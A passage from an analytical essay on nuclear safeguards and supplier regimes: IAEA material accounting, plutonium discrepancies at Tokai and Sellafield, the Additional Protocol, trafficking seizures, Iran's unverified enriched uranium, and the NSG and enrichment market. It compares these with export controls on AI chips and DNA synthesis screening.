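N is the number of cans, d the number emptied, and β the chance that inspectors miss every emptied can. A thief could instead take 40 grams from every can. Each can would then be only 2% short, which a quick check with a radiation detector might miss. Inspectors therefore also send a few samples for exact analysis, many of them to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria.

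Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material in the months between visits. If a seal on a store is intact and the camera shows nobody entering, they do not have to measure the contents again. They call this continuity of knowledge. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) put the availability of its cameras, electronic seals and automatic instruments above 99.9%. At seven Canadian sites, software now helps inspectors review the pictures.

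Reactors are easy to check because inspectors can count fuel assemblies. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium as gas, liquid or powder are much harder. For every such plant that holds or processes more than one significant quantity, IAEA staff calculate a material balance and test it statistically.

### Why the books never quite balance

The balance gives a figure called material unaccounted for (MUF):

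MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing was lost, but no real plant achieves this. Some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, some goes out with the waste in amounts that the operator can only estimate, and every scale has some error. MUF can even be negative, when staff find more material than the records show. Inspectors therefore ask whether the figure is larger than ordinary errors would explain.

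Ordinary measurement errors can produce large discrepancies in a big plant's accounts. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected error of about 1% for plants of this kind, or about 80 kg a year at Rokkasho, which is ten significant quantities.

Inspectors need a loss much larger than that before they can be confident. If they accept one false alarm in twenty years, they have to set the alarm at 1.645 times the uncertainty, or about 132 kg. A real loss has a 95% chance of setting it off only if it is larger than the alarm level by the same margin again:

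2 × 1.645 × 80 ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. The physicist Marvin Miller reached a similar figure, 246 kg, in *Are IAEA Safeguards on Plutonium Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* (1990).

More frequent balances help a great deal. Instruments that weigh tanks and sample liquids while the plant runs can produce a balance every week. In a week the plant separates about 154 kg, so a 1% error is 1.5 kg and a sudden loss of about 5 kg would stand out. (The true figure would be higher, because measuring the material still inside the equipment adds its own error.)

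A slow theft is harder to catch. Taking 154 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error, would yield a significant quantity in a year. If the weekly errors were independent, they would partly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 11 kg over the year and a detectable loss of about 36 kg. But a badly calibrated tank gives the same error every week. If all the error were of that kind, the uncertainty over the year would again be 80 kg, however often staff calculated the balance.

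Cameras and radiation detectors can detect a theft that accounting would miss, because a thief has to carry the plutonium out of the building. Japan's next plutonium plant, a fuel factory that it expects to complete by March 2028, will rely heavily on automatic instruments that send their readings to inspectors. So Miller's objection is correct about accounting alone, but it does not show that someone could remove 200 kg unseen. It does show that inspectors at a large plant depend on continuous monitoring, which accounting cannot replace if it stops.

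### Missing plutonium at Tokai and Sellafield

Two plants at Tokai in Japan had large discrepancies. At one, a fuel factory, about 70 kg of plutonium had built up as dust inside the equipment, which became public in 1994. The IAEA had known roughly how much was there, but nobody could measure it exactly while it was stuck to the machinery. The operator had to stop production, clean the machinery and install better-designed equipment, and it took about two years to get the amount below 10 kg.

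The second case was at the reprocessing plant on the same site. In January 2003 Japanese officials said 206 kg was missing out of about 6,900 kg separated since 1977. This 3% gap was three times the error in the Rokkasho example. After recalculating, they concluded that most of it had gone into the waste or decayed into another element, which left 59 kg unexplained. There is no evidence of theft, but the explanation relied on new estimates of old waste and came a quarter of a century after the first loss.

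At Sellafield in England, the accounts for 2003–04 showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The operator said this was normal measurement error, and by the standard above it probably was. Soon afterwards, a larger gap in the accounts helped lead staff to a leak at the site's newer reprocessing plant. In April 2005 they found that a broken pipe had spilled about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing about 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities), into a sealed concrete chamber. The leak had probably begun the previous summer. The pipe fed a tank that hung freely so that staff could weigh its contents, and the tank's movement had cracked the pipe.

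Workers recovered the liquid, and none of it had left the building. But for at least eight months, nobody noticed that 20 significant quantities were in the wrong place. The IAEA's detection goal for separated plutonium is one month.

### The Additional Protocol

Accounting failed differently in Iraq, where the secret programme used undeclared material at places inspectors had no right to visit. Before 1991 inspectors had found nothing missing from the material Iraq declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash plan to extract HEU from research reactor fuel that inspectors checked every six months. Iraq hoped to make a bomb before inspectors could react, but the war interrupted the work.

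The IAEA's board responded in May 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to add to its safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it must report much more, including uranium mines, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can swab surfaces for particles.

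For a state without the protocol, the IAEA can conclude only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. For a state with one, after several years of checking, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material did, which IAEA staff call the "broader conclusion". The IAEA sorted the 190 states it inspected in 2024 as follows.

| Conclusion for 2024 | States | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use | 75 | Protocol in force, evaluation finished |
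| Declared material stayed in peaceful use | 61 | Protocol in force, evaluation unfinished |
| Declared material stayed in peaceful use | 31 | No protocol |
| Material at particular sites stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards under agreed terms | 8 | India, Israel, Pakistan and the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT |
| No conclusion | 15 | States that still have an old agreement meant for countries with very little material |

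By mid-2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, while 47 states under safeguards, including Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, did not. The protocol is voluntary, so a government planning a secret programme can decline it. Refusing does attract suspicion, though some states without one, such as Brazil, have long argued that the nuclear-armed states should disarm before asking others to accept more inspection.

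The agency has limited resources for this work. It has more than 200,000 significant quantities under safeguards, most of it plutonium still inside spent fuel. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350 inspectors and a budget of €384 million for the whole agency, with somewhat over a third going to safeguards. In 2025 inspectors collected nearly 1,000 samples and made nearly 3,000 field visits, an average of a little over two for each of the more than 1,300 sites they have to cover. Massimo Aparo, the IAEA's head of safeguards, described the department as more "financially strained than ever before" (quoted in Madden, 2026, *Viewpoint*).

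To decide where to look, IAEA staff estimate how long each possible route to bomb material would take a given country. They class routes of two years or less as near-term and those of five years or more as long-term. Short routes and those involving HEU or separated plutonium get the most inspection. By mid-2025 the agency had applied its latest version of this method to 45 states with the broader conclusion. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. This is a sensible way to ration inspections, but a state that intends to cheat would benefit from earning the broader conclusion, because it could then expect fewer visits.

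### Theft and the trafficking record

Safeguards are meant to catch governments diverting material and do little against theft. They also do not cover most of the world's HEU and separated plutonium, which nuclear-armed states hold outside any inspection. The main public evidence on theft is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report voluntarily.

ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA report* (2026) counts 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts. Very few of the incidents involved material usable in a bomb. *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (Feder, 2026) reports that only 14% involved nuclear material of any kind. Most of the others involved radioactive sources, such as those in hospital equipment, or contaminated material. Of all the incidents, 359 had a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious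 use. Power Technology's earlier *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* listed 290 such cases, of which 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium.

These are the best-documented seizures:

| Date | Place | Material |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Podolsk, Russia | 1.5 kg of uranium at 90% |
| May 1994 | Tengen, Germany | 6 g of plutonium |
| June 1994 | Near Murmansk, Russia | About 4.5 kg of uranium at about 20% |
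| August 1994 | Munich airport | 363 g of plutonium |
| December 1994 | Prague | 2.7 kg of uranium at 88% |
| June 2003 | Georgia's border with Armenia | About 170 g of uranium at 89% |
| February 2006 | Tbilisi, Georgia | About 80 g of uranium at 89% |
| March 2010 | Tbilisi, Georgia | 18 g of uranium at 89% |
| June 2011 | Chisinau, Moldova | About 4 g of HEU |

The uranium in the table contains about 5 kg of uranium-235 in total, a fifth of a significant quantity. The amounts have also shrunk, from kilograms in the early 1990s, when the Soviet collapse left stores poorly guarded and workers unpaid, to grams since 2003.

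The Podolsk thief, an engineer named Leonid Smirnov, exploited his plant's material accounting, which allowed for a loss of about 3% in processing. Over several months in 1992 he took a little uranium at a time and kept the total within the allowance, so the books showed nothing wrong. Police found the uranium by luck when they stopped him with acquaintances whom they suspected of stealing batteries. In nearly every known case, the owners had not reported the material missing before police found it.

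The seizures do not show how much material thieves have taken. If the police catch a fraction q of thefts, there are (1 − q) ÷ q undiscovered thefts for each seizure. With 14 seizures, catching half would mean 14 undiscovered thefts, and catching a tenth would mean 126. The database does not provide a way to determine q. Many of the arrests came from sting operations in which police posed as buyers, so the record mostly shows sellers who had no customer. A thief who already had a buyer would be less likely to appear in it. Several sellers said their few grams were samples from a larger stock, which investigators mostly never found. The sellers may have been lying to raise the price.

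No group has shown any sign of having enough material for a bomb in the thirty years since the worst period of theft. Seizures have also become smaller, which fits with the better locks, fences and detectors that American and Russian officials installed together until their cooperation largely ended in 2014. This evidence makes large undiscovered thefts less likely, but it is weak evidence about thefts in the early 1990s, and HEU stolen then would still be usable.

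### Iran's stock since June 2025

The IAEA closely monitored Iran's uranium enriched to 60% until June 2025. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates the stock on 13 June 2025 at 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Iran also had 184.1 kg of uranium enriched to up to 20% and more than six tonnes enriched to up to 5%.

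Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran's foreign minister wrote that day that his country would take special measures to protect its nuclear material, and that the agency replied that Iran had to declare any movement of it. The United States struck three of the sites on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran has not declared any movement of the material.

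Diplomacy has restored very little access. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the agency's board demanded an account of the uranium. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the remaining inspections stopped. Of the 22 facilities Iran has declared, inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station. Thirteen of the 22 were undamaged in the 2025 attacks, including Bushehr's three units, so bomb damage alone does not explain Iran's refusal to allow inspections.

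Nobody outside Iran knows where the uranium is. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the agency and Western governments believe most of it is intact. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a research group in Washington, judged that Iran probably moved much of its HEU into the Isfahan tunnels before the strikes. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. The institute has since said that some of the stock may also be buried at Fordow and two tunnel sites near Natanz. In January 2026 the agency told Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that the material was still in peaceful use.

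The goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity of HEU within one month, and this gap in inspections has lasted almost eighteen months. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). The day before, Iran had argued in a statement to IAEA member states that the United States could use inspection findings to plan attacks (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*). Iran pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme.

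That argument serves Iran's interests, but the problem is real. A country that declares its material honestly reveals the location to a board that includes the United States, which has already bombed declared sites twice. Other governments may conclude that declaring a stock makes it a target. But the treaty still requires Iran to declare its stock, and Iran was under investigation for undeclared material long before the bombing.

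Even if inspectors fully returned, they might not be able to account for all the material. Some containers would be intact, but others might be crushed, buried or missing. If Iran said that the bombing had destroyed a tenth of its 60% enriched stock, the claim would cover 44 kg of uranium containing about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. To test the claim, inspectors would have to look for contamination and wreckage, possibly under a collapsed tunnel. The agency has already accepted one permanent gap in its records on Iran. In 2022 Iran removed the cameras that the agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, and the IAEA (2025) says it can never restore its knowledge of the centrifuges built afterwards.

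### Counting chips and DNA orders

AI chips are easier to count than plutonium because each one is a separate object that can carry a serial number. A chip register would therefore resemble a list of fuel assemblies, with no measurement error. The difficulty is the number of chips. If Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced chips is right, a register that was 99.9% complete would still miss about 20,000. By the earlier calculation, 1,000 are enough to reach the European threshold in about six months. Chips also break and wear out, so an owner could report working ones as scrap unless inspectors saw the remains.

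A register shows who bought a chip but not where it is now. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. If a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia replies that quickly to a server in Singapore, it cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 km from Singapore. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require sellers of export-controlled chips to build in some kind of location check and to tell the US government when chips turned up in the wrong place.

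Location checks on AI chips work like seals on nuclear material. If a chip stops replying, it may be broken, switched off or smuggled, and someone has to go and look, just as when a surveillance camera loses power. A reply from the right building doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. Uranium in a declared reactor, by contrast, is hard to use for anything else without moving it.

DNA companies keep records of what they have sold and to whom. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry group behind the common screening rules, commit to keeping them for at least eight years. After an outbreak, investigators could search those records for a matching order. They could also spot a customer whose orders looked harmless individually but not together, though only if all the orders went to the same company, because companies do not pool their records.

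Material accounting like the IAEA's is not possible for DNA, because a laboratory can copy a fragment millions of times in an afternoon, so the amount on its shelves need not match the amount it bought. The weights of a trained AI model are just as easy to copy. Accounting works for uranium, plutonium and chips because nobody can make more of them without a large industrial plant.

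## Keeping suppliers few and under common rules

Very few countries have built an enrichment or reprocessing plant without buying some of the equipment abroad. Since the early 1970s, the governments of exporting countries have therefore tried to agree on what their companies may sell and on what conditions. An agreement that leaves out an important supplier does little, because buyers refused elsewhere can turn to that supplier.

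### Two groups and their lists

The NPT's export rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making fissile material but doesn't define the phrase. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to write a definition. Their list became known as the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. The Zangger Committee now has 39 members. By its own account, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), it is an informal body whose decisions have no status in international law. Each member applies them through its own export rules.

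India's 1974 test came four months before the IAEA published the list, and its plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. France, an important exporter, belonged to neither the treaty nor the committee. In 1975 France and six other suppliers began meeting in London, and those meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 member governments. Its rules cover equipment and also technology, such as designs and software. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, they apply to sales to every state without nuclear weapons, while the Zangger conditions apply only to those outside the treaty.

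The Nuclear Suppliers Group's own chronology shows how the rules grew:

| Rule | Adopted | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| NSG trigger list | 1978 | Safeguards on material that the exported equipment makes or handles |
| Full-scope safeguards | 1992 | Safeguards on all the buyer country's nuclear material, including what it did not import |
| Dual-use list | 1992 | A licence for listed goods that also have ordinary industrial uses |
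| Catch-all | 2004 | A licence even for unlisted goods, if they may be meant for a nuclear explosive |
| Enrichment and reprocessing conditions | 2011 | Extra conditions on the buyer country, including an Additional Protocol |
| Fuel access | 2012 | Support for buyers' access to nuclear fuel |

The group added the two 1992 rules after inspectors learned how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its secret programme.

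Suppose a company wants to sell vacuum pumps abroad. It applies to its own government for a licence, and officials check whether the pump is on the dual-use list. The list had some 65 entries when it began, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*. Officials also ask whether the pump suits the buyer's declared use, whether the buyer has a history of secret purchases, and whether the buyer's country could stop the pump going elsewhere. If they refuse the licence, they tell the other members. A government that later receives the same request from the same buyer is supposed to consult the government that refused before deciding.

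The Nuclear Suppliers Group neither approves exports nor verifies that members apply its rules (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Export controls put little burden on ordinary trade. Controls of every kind, nuclear and otherwise, cover about 2% of the European Union's exports and block 0.04%.

The lists also have to change with the technology. The Zangger Committee added detail on centrifuges in 1984 and made its largest expansion in 1994, and the NSG finished a full review in 2013 with 54 amendments. The NSG's technical experts also discuss removing goods that have become too common to control. Items leave the list for that reason even if they remain just as useful to a bomb programme.

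### Four companies

Enrichment is far more concentrated than the trade in parts. The table below totals Kristensen and Korda's plant-by-plant figures for 2025, in millions of SWU a year. The last two columns add expansions that companies expect to finish, or that analysts expect from satellite images, by about 2030.

| Company | 2025 | Share | About 2030 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom (Russia) | 29.0 | 45% | 29.0 | 39% |
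| Urenco (plants in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States) | 17.5 | 27% | 20.0 | 27% |
| CNNC (China) | About 11 | 17% | 15.5–17 | 22% |
| Orano (France) | 7.5 | 12% | 10.0 | 13% |

All other plants in the world, including those of Iran, Pakistan and North Korea, together add about 0.3 million SWU, or half a percent of the world total. That is still enough for about 60 significant quantities of HEU a year, so plants with a tiny share of the market can account for much of the danger.

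High costs and low prices have kept the number of enrichment companies small. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives a spot price of $160 per SWU in 2010 and $60 in March 2016. Demand fell after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but operators kept their centrifuges running because stopping and restarting them is expensive. Orano's predecessor abandoned a planned $2 billion plant in Idaho. The American company now called Centrus had estimated that a plant of 3.8 million SWU in Ohio would cost $3.5 billion, but it got no further than a demonstration. Low prices kept newcomers out for about a decade, independently of export rules.

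Those figures also show why a country with one or two reactors gains little from enriching its own fuel. The 130,000 SWU that a large reactor needs each year cost about $12 million at the March 2022 price of $92. At the Ohio plant's estimated cost per unit, building the capacity to supply them would have cost about $120 million, before running costs, and small plants usually cost more per unit. Prices have risen a good deal since 2022, which shortens the payback, but the gain is still small. Enrichment accounts for only about 5% of the cost of nuclear electricity.

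### Offering fuel in place of plants

Suppliers have used this arithmetic to offer countries fuel, or a share in a plant abroad, in return for not building their own. The first large example was Eurodif, a French plant that began operating in the late 1970s with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran as part-owners. The partners were entitled to some of the enriched uranium but had no access to the technology. Russia set up a similar centre at Angarsk in Siberia in 2007, with Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine as shareholders, and in 2010 added a reserve of LEU there for countries whose supply fails. The IAEA's own reserve, in Kazakhstan, received its first uranium in 2019.

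The offer works only if buyers trust the sellers. Iran paid for its share of Eurodif but, after the 1979 revolution, did not get the uranium it expected, and its officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home. The reserves are meant to remove that excuse by protecting buyers if a supplier breaks a contract for political reasons, which suppliers have rarely done to a country in good standing with the IAEA. A government that wants enrichment for prestige, or to keep the option of building a bomb, loses nothing by turning the offer down.

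### The expansion since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the glut. American and European power companies began looking for other suppliers, and the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers that run out on 1 January 2028. Sobalvarro (2025) estimated that without Russian supplies the United States would be short of about a quarter of the enriched uranium it needs. According to Power Magazine, American demand is about 15 million SWU a year, while domestic capacity available in the near term is likely to be 8.8 million.

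Western companies are adding enrichment capacity to fill the gap. IPFM's *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) describes 2.5 million SWU of new capacity in the Netherlands, Germany and New Mexico. In October 2026 Urenco finished the sixth of eight new cascades in New Mexico. It has also begun a separate 2.1 million SWU extension there and expects it to start producing in 2032. According to IPFM's *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), Orano plans to raise the capacity of its French plant from 7.5 to 10 million SWU, with the first production from the expansion in 2028, and has applied to build a 7.4 million SWU plant in Tennessee.

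The newcomers to uranium enrichment are American. Centrus now runs a single cascade of 16 centrifuges. Under a $900 million government contract, it plans to make 12 tonnes of HALEU a year and expects its first new capacity in 2029. General Matter, a start-up, has leased land in Paducah, Kentucky, from the energy department. Another company wants to enrich uranium in Paducah with lasers. BWXT, which makes reactors for the US Navy, is to build a pilot centrifuge plant in Tennessee.

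If all these plans succeed, the United States will go from two enrichment companies to six. No new country would start enriching uranium, which is the main concern of non-proliferation rules. But more companies, subcontractors and engineers would know how the machines work, and the knowledge could leak from any of them.

China is expanding its enrichment capacity faster than any other country. Besides the new plant at Emeishan, Zhang found two others in satellite images, at Lanzhou and Hanzhong, each able to do 1.5 to 2 million SWU a year. Together the three could raise China's capacity to between 15.5 and 17 million SWU a year by 2027. In 2023 the World Nuclear Association expected China to reach 17 million only in 2030. Zhang calculates that the reactors China plans to have by 2030 will need about 14.3 million SWU a year, so CNNC could have a surplus to export.

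The line between civil and military enrichment is also weakening. BWXT's plant exists because American policy keeps foreign-designed centrifuges, such as Urenco's, out of military work. The plant is meant to make HEU for naval reactors and fuel for producing tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the British government asked Urenco to help restart production of reactor fuel for defence. Neither step breaks the NPT, because both countries already have nuclear weapons. But a company that sells fuel to the world on the promise of peaceful use will find that promise harder to defend if it also supplies a navy.

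### Why rivals have kept the same rules

Russia and China together have about three-fifths of the world's enrichment capacity, so no set of supply rules can work without them. The Soviet Union was one of the NSG's seven founders, and China joined in 2004. Members have a commercial reason to stay, because common conditions keep a supplier that requires safeguards from losing sales to one that doesn't. Most also prefer that their neighbours not have the bomb.

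The group has survived some serious breaches. Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India in 2001 although 32 of the 34 members had said this would contradict its commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. Russia argued that the fuel was needed for reactor safety, which the rules allow as an exception. The rules also exempt contracts signed before the 1992 requirement for full-scope safeguards, and in 2004 China used that exemption to justify selling reactors to Pakistan. Other members objected that the document China cited was not a supply contract, but the reactors went ahead.

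The NSG made the largest exception in 2008, when the United States asked it to exempt India from the full-scope requirement. The group had adopted that requirement to stop such trade with countries outside the NPT. In return, India promised to follow the NSG's rules, continue its pause on nuclear testing, sign an Additional Protocol and open its civil plants to inspection. Supporters could say that this brought a large nuclear industry under some of the rules for the first time. Critics answered that India got the trade and kept its bombs. India opened none of its reprocessing plants to the IAEA, and Reitmann notes complaints that material still passes between its civil and military sites.

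Each of the three most powerful members has bent the rules for a country it wanted to please, but the text of the rules has survived because changing it takes a unanimous vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) expected the unanimity rule to deter any rollback, at least in the short term, even if suppliers began to put national interests first. The same rule blocks improvements and new members. The group has argued about admitting India since 2008 and has also failed to agree on Pakistan.

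Russia has not left either group since 2022. In May 2026 the Russian Federation (2026) told the NPT review conference that it bases its export controls on the lists of both groups and carries out their decisions "in a timely manner and without delay". The NSG has also kept amending its lists, and the IAEA published the latest versions in April 2026. But Reitmann reports that members now share less information with governments they see as rivals, and the system of refusals depends on that information. If Germany turns down a buyer and Russia never hears of it, the buyer can try again in Russia without either government breaking the written rules.

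A Russian sale to North Korea would be a harder test. The two countries signed a treaty in 2024 that mentions cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy. North Korea has no safeguards in force, so any export from the trigger list would be a clear violation.

### Saudi Arabia and South Korea

The newest strain on the common supplier rules comes from the United States, which signed an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia on 22 July 2026 that would last 30 years. The agreement opens a path to uranium enrichment in the kingdom, possibly with American technology, at up to 20%. Reaching that level takes over nine-tenths of the work needed for weapons grade. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) objects most to the lack of any requirement to adopt the Additional Protocol. The deal instead relies on a bilateral inspection arrangement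 that appears to cover only the sites where the two countries work together. Saudi officials have said openly that they would match an Iranian bomb.

The agreement conflicts with the spirit of the NSG's 2011 conditions and possibly with their wording. The conditions call for an Additional Protocol before any transfer of enrichment technology, but they also accept certain other safeguards arrangements in the meantime. Members wrote that alternative for Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other's plants through a joint agency. American lawyers could argue that the Saudi arrangement also qualifies. If other members accept that argument, Russia and China can use it for their own customers.

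Enrichment would have to wait for a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense. Saudi Arabia has no power reactors, so on the figures above an honest study would probably find that it doesn't. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) questioned whether American officials were serious about the study, but described a reported clause that would bar the Saudis from seeking enrichment technology elsewhere for ten years if the study found against enrichment. That clause is the best argument for the deal, because without an agreement the kingdom could turn to another supplier at once. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) favoured approval with steps to limit the danger.

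Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. The committees' 90-day review period began when they returned from recess, Parks (2026) reported in *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress*. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expected the agreement to come into force in December (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). The president has also said that the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, but its text contains no such condition.

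Within days of the signing, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that Washington could not allow the Saudis what it withheld from South Korea, an ally. Kim drew the same connection in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*. The United States had already agreed in principle in November 2025 to support South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful use, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*. Formal talks opened in June 2026, Park (2026) reported in *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*. A month later, the diplomatic correspondent 유 (2026) judged in *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건* that the talks were going much more slowly than either side had expected.

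South Korea has the better economic case. It runs about 26 gigawatts of reactors, which need some 3.4 million SWU of enrichment a year, enough for a commercial-size plant. It also has an Additional Protocol in force. But it once had a weapons programme, and polls show that many of its citizens want a bomb. If the United States approves both requests, the next country to ask will have precedents for enriching without an Additional Protocol and for enriching beside a nuclear-armed enemy.

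### When a part has 59 makers

A government that fails to get a complete plant can try to buy the parts. Sastry and colleagues give between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item on the dual-use list, so "few suppliers" seems a poor description of the nuclear trade. How much this matters depends on how reliably each maker spots a false order. If each refuses independently with probability r, all n of them refuse with probability rⁿ. If r is 95%, six makers all refuse 74% of the time, but 59 all refuse only 5% of the time.

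A centrifuge plant needs many different goods, though, and the buyer has to get every one. Suppose it needs ten. If each has six makers, the chance of finding a seller for all ten is about one in 600,000:

(1 − 0.95⁶)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000017

If each has 59 makers, the chance is about 61%. The control therefore depends mostly on the small number of goods that have few makers, and dropping one of those from the list does more harm than dropping several that have many makers.

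Real refusals are not independent. Shared notices of refusal make the second maker more careful than the first, which lowers a buyer's odds. But a front company good enough to fool one maker will probably fool others, so the true odds for a determined buyer are much better than one in 600,000. Buyers can also make some parts themselves or accept worse ones.

### AI chips: fewer suppliers, without a suppliers' group

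The chip industry depends on fewer suppliers at some steps than the nuclear trade does at any. Besides TSMC's and ASML's hold on manufacturing, a single German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors for ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. One government, the Dutch, has kept all of these machines out of China by refusing to allow their export. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory used with them.

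The chip industry has no equivalent of the NSG. The closest is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on exports of dual-use technology among 42 states. It also decides by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block new controls. The United States therefore acted alone in October 2022 and then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their own equipment makers. Nuclear suppliers apply one set of conditions to every buyer, and the countries whose cooperation matters most are members of the NSG. Chip controls are aimed at China, which is outside Wassenaar and has a strong incentive to get around them.

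American policy has also changed direction several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for sales to China of the best AI chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, after Nvidia designed slower chips to fit just under the first ones |
| January 2025 | A worldwide system of quotas by country, which the Commerce Department dropped in May |
| April 2025 | A licence requirement for the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China |
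| August 2025 | Permission to sell the H20, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell China the much stronger H200, for a 25% share |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |

No nuclear supplier has ever published a price for waiving its own rule. A serious argument for selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China was that Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia would have less reason to build up a rival. But once the H20 was on sale again, the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying it, which suggests that the government had already decided to do without the chip.

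The November rule deals with a gap that has no close nuclear parallel. A Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in a country such as Malaysia without importing anything. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month that, since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost such access completely.

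China's own chips have improved within limits. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made 7-nanometre-generation chips since about 2022 with older lithography machines by printing each layer in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. In June 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Outside estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had obtained chips made by TSMC through an intermediary. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which produced the required light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for one by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

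AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input that can be withheld from others the way plutonium can. Smugglers get chips into China, the few leading companies will not stay ahead for ever, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

Sastry and colleagues mean something narrower by the word, that the owner of a chip can keep others from using it. That is true, although smuggling shows that control over who becomes an owner is imperfect, as it is for centrifuge parts. The disagreement is over whether keeping chips from a rival also keeps the capability from it. Moonshot's expectation suggests that it does for a while. A delay of months helps a government trying to stay ahead, but it is much less useful to one that wants nobody else to have the capability at all. The commentary accepts that delay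 can be useful, describing export controls as a way to gain time.

The contrast it draws with uranium, that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in few places, is overstated because many countries mine uranium. The ability to enrich it is scarce, but others can learn it. China bought about 1.5 million SWU a year of centrifuge capacity from Russia, then designed its own machines, and now has about seven times that much. Nobody tried hard to prevent this, because China already had the bomb, but it still shows how quickly a large industrial country can stop needing its supplier. Lithography is a harder technology but the same kind of problem.

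### DNA: many sellers and little law

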